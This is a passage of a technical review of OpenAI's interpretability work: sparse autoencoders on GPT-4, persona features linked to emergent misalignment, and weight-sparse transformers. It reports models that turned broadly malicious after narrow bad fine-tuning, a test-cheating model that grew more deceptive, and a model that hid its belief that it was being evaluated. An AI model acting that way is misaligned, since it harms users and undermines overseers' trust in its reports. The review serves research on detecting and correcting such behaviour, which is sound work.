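# OpenAI's interpretability research after 2023: sparse autoencoders and sparse circuits

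## How did OpenAI extract 16 million features from GPT-4, and how good are they?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Engineers design the model's training procedure but not the resulting mechanism, which consists of a very large collection of learned numbers called weights. For each input, the model uses its weights to compute further numbers called activations.

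GPT-4 is a transformer, a network of stacked layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Layers contain neurons, units that each produce one activation. Researchers long struggled to interpret networks by working out what each neuron responds to, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

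The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. According to Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so a model can give each concept a direction instead of a neuron. Researchers call such a direction a feature if it corresponds to a concept people can recognise. A circuit is the set of internal parts and the connections between them that carries out one behaviour. Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means removing it or fixing it at its average value and seeing what changes. In steering, they add or subtract a direction in the activations to change what the model does.

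A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds features by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set.

OpenAI published its main paper on SAEs, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in June 2024. The paper came from the interpretability group of the Superalignment team, a team OpenAI had disbanded a few weeks earlier.

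### The method

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, with one number for each latent. A latent is one unit of the SAE and has its own direction in activation space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number in z, to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors. It uses no labels for concepts. Researchers hope that allowing only a few latents to be active at once will lead the SAE to learn the directions that the model itself uses, because those would rebuild the activations best.

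Something has to keep the number of active latents small. Earlier SAEs relied on a penalty in the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total size of the latents' values. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but the penalty controls that number only indirectly, so they have to tune λ to get the number they want. The penalty also pushes every value toward zero, including values that were correct.

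Gao and colleagues switched to a design that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, the k-sparse autoencoder:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder weights, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and whoever trains the SAE picks k directly.

A toy example shows the difference between TopK and the L1 penalty. The activations have three numbers, and the SAE has four latents, with k = 2 and b = 0. The latents stand for French text, with direction (1, 0, 0), negation (0, 1, 0), legal language (0, 0, 1) and computer code (0, 0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. If a token in a French contract has x = (3, 0.5, 2), the encoder takes the product of x with each direction and gets 3, 0.5, 2 and −1.3. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2, so z = (3,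 0, 2, 0), the decoder returns (3, 0, 2), and the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. A researcher would read off "French text" and "legal language". To get the same two latents with the L1 penalty, λ has to rise to 1. The best values for those latents are then 2.5 and 1.5, and the squared error is 0.75, three times as large as with TopK.

Another problem with very large SAEs is that many latents die during training, meaning that they stop activating on any input, and the computation used on them is wasted. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. In Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Part of OpenAI's remedy is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to exactly the direction it writes.

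The rest of the remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK. It flags a latent as dead after, typically, 10 million tokens without activity. It then takes the error that the live latents leave behind, e = x − x̂, and has the dead latents with the highest values (typically 512 of them) produce their own reconstruction of it, ê. The full loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. In the toy case the leftover is (0, 0.5, 0), and a dead latent would get a training signal for accounting for it, and with that a chance of coming back into use. AuxK adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

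### The GPT-4 run and the scaling laws

The team trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, a tiny OpenAI model from 2019, and on a series of models of increasing size that ends with GPT-4. For GPT-4, they used the residual stream five sixths of the way through the layers, which should hold many features without being devoted entirely to predicting the next token. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. At the end of training, 7% of its latents were dead, which leaves nearly 15 million. OpenAI called all 16 million "features" in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the paper. That is generous, since the company also said that many of them activate with no clear pattern.

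Whether a bigger SAE is worth paying for depends on how fast the error falls with size. Gao and colleagues expressed the error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. For compute C, as a fraction of the compute that went into GPT-4's pretraining (the main stage of its training), the lowest error they could reach followed the curve

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

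The curve is smooth but shallow: halving the part above the 0.09 floor takes almost 4,000 times the compute. They also had doubts about this way of measuring. An SAE with more latents has an easier task to begin with, so a lower error need not mean better latents. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling, and fitted the result to the number of latents n and the number of active latents k together:

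L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.51 with 16,384 latents and 0.42 with 131,072. The second term does not depend on n, so adding latents cannot bring the error below about 0.20. The team had not expected this floor, because a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They guess that part of the activations is closer to noise than to concepts.

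Two other trends increase the compute the method needs for newer models. An SAE needs more latents to reach the same error on a larger language model, and the number of training tokens it needs grows roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. The team ran out of compute before the 16-million-latent SAE's error stopped falling.

### Four measures of quality

Low reconstruction error is not enough to show that an SAE's features are good. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having one latent for each possible vector, but nobody would learn anything from it. So the team scored its SAEs in four other ways.

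Downstream loss measures how well GPT-4 predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Earlier work used a scale on which 0% means setting the residual stream to zero and 100% means no damage, and the 16-million-feature SAE scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues considered that scale far too lenient, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They instead estimated how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model that predicts equally badly, and the answer was 10% of GPT-4's, which is a heavy loss for a replacement at only one layer.

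The second measure is the recovery of features one would expect to find. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text, or whether a person is an athlete. For each task they looked for the single latent zᵢ that best predicts the answer y, by minimising the average of

−y log σ(wzᵢ + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(wzᵢ + b))

over i, w and b, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On GPT-4 this score improved throughout training, although nothing in the training rewarded it, and it beat the 0.600 that single entries of the residual stream achieve. The obvious weakness is that researchers have to decide beforehand which features are natural.

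Explainability is harder to score. A researcher who looks only at texts that activate a latent can easily settle on too broad an explanation. One unit in earlier work activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "activates on *stop*" scored well. The team wanted explanations that cover most of a latent's activations (recall) and little else (precision). To keep costs down, they used an automatic method that can express only short token patterns with wildcards. By this standard, TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of latents trained with the L1 penalty, and slightly lower precision. In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, the team replaced every latent's value with the value its explanation predicts. In the best case, the model then did better than a table of which token tends to follow which, but the explanations still missed most of what the SAE had captured.

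The last measure is the sparsity of a latent's effects. If latents are real building blocks of the computation, ablating one should change the model's scores for only a few possible next tokens. In GPT-2 small, ablating a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for ablating an entry of the residual stream.

SAEs with more latents generally did better on these measures. But the detailed results for explainability and sparsity of effects come from GPT-2 small, so there is less evidence about the quality of the 16 million GPT-4 latents. OpenAI did show some striking examples, including one that activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others respond to the same concept in several languages, or to technical notions such as rings in algebra. When OpenAI forced a profanity latent in GPT-2 small to negative values, the model swore much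 less, though it still sometimes copied swearwords from the prompt.

The conference version of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a large fraction of randomly sampled latent activations do not yet fit a single concept, especially in GPT-4. TopK forces every token to use exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a dense legal term. The SAEs processed text in stretches of only 64 tokens, perhaps too short for GPT-4's more interesting behaviour. OpenAI added that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid, and that finding features at one point in a model does not show how the model computes and uses them. It released its code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and an online viewer for browsing latents, but only the viewer covers GPT-4.

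### Do SAEs beat simpler tools?

All four measures describe the SAE, but none shows that it helps with a practical task. The most damaging criticism concerned this question of usefulness. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested SAEs on one such task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. They expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

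The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with DeepMind's SAEs and about 4,000 training prompts. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capitals. The linear probe scored 0.999 on this set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single latent could fit the training data. Around 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information, since a probe given only their reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than the original probe on unfamiliar prompts and 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

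A single task is limited evidence, and Smith and colleagues list reasons why this one may have suited SAEs badly. "Harmful intent" might be too vague a concept for a few latents to capture. Their SAEs were also a different type from OpenAI's. But other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple baselines on 113 classification tasks and found no general advantage. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that plain prompting beat SAEs both at detecting a concept and at steering a model toward it. DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it, but said SAEs were still worth keeping as a tool.

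Defenders of SAEs accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, note that in each of the failures the researcher names the concept beforehand. A probe should do better on such tasks, since the SAE's version of an activation contains less information than the original. But a probe can't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, whereas an SAE can provide a long list of candidate concepts. Their examples include finding which themes in news headlines predict clicks. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives another example, in which a search through the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, revealed that the model had learned to produce the phrase "I hope it is correct" in response to math prompts with a certain format.

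DeepMind's own project supports the defence. A latent for question marks separated the harmless training prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution. Discovery is the best argument for SAEs, but they are not the only way to do it, since Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws of this kind with simple methods too. The laboratories still use SAEs for discovery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied them at OpenAI to models that had learned to misbehave, and Anthropic listed SAE features among the tools of its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

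It is also unclear whether SAEs find a model's real features at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, and counted how many each type of SAE recovered. When all features were equally common, OpenAI's TopK type found 99.9% of them, and three rival types found almost none. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%. These results favor OpenAI's design, but the missing features were the rare ones, which are the main reason for wanting 16 million latents. TopK's lead may also depend on the choice of k. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

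Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when single latents had to predict known concepts. The mildest variant was not fully random, since a latent could still turn up to 37 degrees away from its starting direction. The result still weakens the evidence from OpenAI's second and third measures, which are much like these, because a good score on them does not show that the SAE has found the model's own concepts.

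By late 2026 the practical dispute had largely settled. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, advise starting with a probe when the target is known and trying plain activation directions first for steering. They see a case for an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features helps with discovery or with many questions at once. Peng and Movva had argued something similar, and DeepMind's team would probably not object. SAEs also have competition in discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Anthropic to describe activations in ordinary sentences. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 using these descriptions found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

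The premise behind SAEs is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, and that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. In November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models have short, testable descriptions. If they and Cammarata are right, SAEs use a lot of compute to work around a problem that models mostly do not have. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and it is too recent for much independent testing. Even so, it gives anyone who trains an SAE a reason to compare it first with the model's own neurons, which takes little compute.

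## How did OpenAI trace emergent misalignment to "persona" features?

In 2025 OpenAI used SAEs to study a puzzling result from outside the company. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The new model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly malicious behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow area. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not be the cause.

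In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied when this happens, what changes inside the model and how to reverse it. They presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026.

### When it happens

The team counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A grader model applied this rule to the tested model's answers to 44 prompts, and the share of misaligned answers was the tested model's misalignment score.

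To test whether the effect was specific to code, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When a user who needed money quickly asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ideas, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

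A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the standard version, so a lack of safety training does not explain the effect. Misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The team rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for insecure code or bad advice, and it became misaligned too. This result matters because the wrong answers used for fine-tuning came from a language model instructed to be wrong, and GPT-4o might have picked up its misalignment by imitating that text. With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became much more misaligned than the standard one. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

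When GPT-4o was trained on human-written data instead (real vulnerable code or wrong maths answers), it gave misaligned answers mostly when it was also becoming incoherent. In versions that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

### How the team found the features

Model diffing means comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version after pretraining alone. They suspected that the concepts behind emergent misalignment form during pretraining.

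The researchers averaged each latent's activation over the 44 prompts in the original GPT-4o and in the fine-tuned models, then ranked the latents by how much their average had risen. Because a large rise may be only a side effect of training, they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and checked whether misaligned answers became more common. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents that could make GPT-4o misaligned and, when the steering was reversed, reduce misalignment in the misaligned models.

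The strongest was latent #10, named for having the tenth-largest rise. In web text it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a German wartime pilot joking about the buildings he shot at. In chats it activates on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

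The team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate the characters who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to make the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model misbehaves on other topics too.

The rise in activation of latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent, separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the team's comparison. Subtracting its direction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). A single persona probably doesn't explain all the misaligned behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations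 but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce errors. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours.

### Early warning and repair

Developers would like to notice such a change before a model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the activation of latent #10 had already risen with 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained on coding answers that cheat on tests. That model showed 0% misalignment on the main evaluation but was more deceptive in other evaluations.

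The team acknowledges that this was a fairly easy case for an early-warning system, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked latents using the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But someone would have to recognise these latents as a bad sign, and the steering test would still require a known behaviour to measure.

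Retraining on between 120 and 200 examples of secure code, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, removed practically all misalignment from the model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, but the resulting model wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good advice seems to suppress the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing what the model learned from the insecure code. Quick repair also may not mean that the problem is shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that near-instant recovery depended on superficial properties of the training data, and that once these were evened out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

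### What the first ranking missed

The original search looked only at latents whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 whose activation fell most. Many of the useful ones respond to answers, explanations or advice. The latent that fell most, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona" latent, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Steering with it produces clear, neutral, practical advice. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, but the other latents in this group increased incoherence.

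Many of the latents whose activation fell could realign a misaligned model but had little power to misalign an aligned one. This suggests that training on bad advice strengthens bad personas and also weakens the default helpful one.

The other follow-up, by Dupre la Tour and Mossing, replaced the ranking itself. Latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, and model diffing requires two closely related models to compare. Attribution works with one model. For a given completion, meaning one possible answer to a prompt, it gives each latent a score at each token of the prompt:

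δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The loss is low when the model gives the completion a high probability, and the gradient g measures how the loss changes as a changes. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along d were fixed at its average. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents, while a single gradient gives an estimate for all of them. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual value and the average.

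Suppose the activation measures 3 along a latent's direction, compared with an average of 1, and the gradient in that direction is −0.2 for a misaligned completion. Then δ = 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4, so fixing the latent at its average would cut the completion's probability to about e^(−0.4), or 67%, of its original value. If the gradient is +0.1 for an aligned completion of the same prompt, δ is −0.2, and the difference between the two scores is 0.6. If another latent rose far more during fine-tuning but had a gradient of zero for both completions, model diffing would rank it highly even though its attribution score would be zero.

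Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and over 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference. The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it makes a model aggressive and extreme, so they called it "provocative". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. It is unclear why the two behaviours share a latent.

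### Do the features explain the behaviour?

Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that a fine-tuned model misbehaves because of that direction. A strong push might produce villainous text through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. OpenAI compared steering to a "blunt instrument". The names given to latents can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes latents in two small models that looked like "AI self-disclaimer" latents, judging by the texts that activate them. Steering with them instead produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other.

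Replications have found the pattern in models other than GPT-4o. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm in Llama and Qwen models. Ablating ten of them cut misalignment substantially but not to zero. In Llama, the activations of the chosen latents also rose by a surprising amount after training on good advice.

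*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger replication in four open-weight models. Steering with the strongest latent made 62% of an aligned Gemma model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. As a control in three of the models, the researchers steered with latents chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect is specific to certain latents. But how much a latent had risen did not predict how strongly it could steer the model. In two models, the latent that best caused misalignment did not consistently reverse it, which suggests that harmful fine-tuning was partly working through something else.

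Blocking the features while the model learns is a better test. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted a small set of persona directions from a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, without using an SAE. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so they matter more for learning the misbehaviour than for producing it later. But the model also failed to learn to give the narrow bad advice in the training data, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to portray any bad character.

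Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided that problem. They penalised a Llama model during fine-tuning whenever selected SAE latents moved in the harmful direction. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task of giving bad advice fell by only about 4%. The result is probably the best evidence that such latents help cause emergent misalignment. However, misalignment returned under longer training, apparently through other latents or layers. The method of blocking also matters. Nadaf cites an experiment in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

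### Where the features come from

OpenAI's explanation implies that the bad characters come from pretraining text. To look for that text, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through their models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 latents that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Not all were harmful, and some had only a sarcastic tone in common. The models' training data is secret, so the researchers used this public collection as a substitute. A document that activates a latent also may not have helped create it.

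They then fine-tuned three models on these documents, recast as answers to user prompts. Misalignment reached at most 4.6%, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% in the same model. So both the content and the form of the data matter, which fits OpenAI's weak results with human-written data. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. They could not tell whether the higher misalignment came from the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style.

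### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that "persona" is the right idea. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt lay from that data. Fine-tuned models tended to answer closer prompts more harmfully, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent relationship between distance and harmfulness.

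They also challenged the idea of a universal misalignment direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against the idea that the models switch to one evil character. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, in which different training sets activate different mixtures of latents, and a persona latent could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data.

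Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. An earlier ICML version, which used a partly different set of models, reported a 65% drop after training on insecure code.

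On this view, the toxic persona latent might reflect confusion between characters rather than the choice of a villain. The large drop in stability after fine-tuning on secure code shows that much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The internal evidence is also modest. In the one model Costa and Vicente examined, the characters' activations varied along fewer directions, but the effect was clear only in the final layers. They accept that collapse and a shift toward a darker character can occur together. They suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role. If the model still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

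## Can a model be trained so that people can read its circuits?

The persona studies identified directions that matter for a behaviour, but they did not trace how the model computes or uses them, which a circuit would show. Researchers often find circuits in a dense model (an ordinary model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero) by linking features from different layers. They get these features from SAEs or from transcoders, which are similar networks trained to imitate what a layer does. The resulting circuit may reflect the SAE or transcoder as well as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model worked.

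Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training language models that people could study directly, without a stand-in. Nearly all the weights in these models are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. The team published the work as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. Leo Gao was also the first author of OpenAI's SAE paper.

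### Training with almost all weights at zero

The models are built much like GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They learned from up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by two OpenAI base models. After each training step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense model and usually lowers the share of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

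These limits should discourage superposition. A neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single entries of the residual stream), so it is hard for the model to spread one concept over many of them. The team also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. One part of the model, a table of which token tends to follow which, stays dense. Its meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

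### How the team finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quote to match the quote that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are very small parts, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge between them is a single nonzero weight. Every node i gets a learned number τᵢ that decides whether it stays. During pruning, the node's activation xᵢ becomes

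H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · x̄ᵢ

where H is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A deleted node therefore stays at its average whatever the input, which is called mean ablation. The training of the τᵢ minimises

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

with c setting the price of a node. H jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right answer.

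OpenAI then tested its circuits with mean ablation, which holds parts of a model at their average activation. The circuits were sufficient, since they still did the task with everything else held at its average, and necessary, since the model failed when only the circuit was ablated.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense ones. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, perhaps because the nonzero weights can be placed in more positions. Training on more data also improved prediction but generally led to larger circuits.

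How the weights become zero probably matters too. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer, a network for images, made its weights more modular but its circuits slightly larger. The pruned models had lost 70% or 90% of their weights, so they were far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models.

### Two circuits in detail

Small circuits can still be hard to understand, so the team also interpreted three by hand, spending about a day on each. Both circuits below depend on attention heads, which let a token collect information from earlier tokens. The current token has a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The head returns an average of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

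The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either type, and another has a positive activation for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the last token is nearly constant, so it always attends to the opening quote. Suppose the query-key score is 6 at the quote and 0 at four other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the quote gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 99%, of the weight. The head copies the quote's type to the last token, and the model predicts the matching closing quote.

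The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand it without knowing the task beforehand. They doubt that this would work for the other two circuits.

In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention channel detects opening brackets. A head with nearly uniform attention then averages the detector's values v over all n tokens so far:

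depth = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

A second head acts as a threshold, and if the depth is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets. This method is flawed because an average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 1 for an opening bracket, v = 0 for any other token, and a threshold of 0.15.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth | Predicted | Correct |
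|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

The researchers predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the model. Even the unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the falling activation of the depth channel. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they held outside the task used to find the circuit.

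The third circuit tracks a variable's type in two steps. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The team could only partly explain this circuit.

### Bridges to ordinary models

The work described so far explains sparse models that nobody would otherwise want to use. To connect such models to ordinary ones, the team trained a sparse model together with bridges, which are learned maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Each attention block and each block of neurons has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

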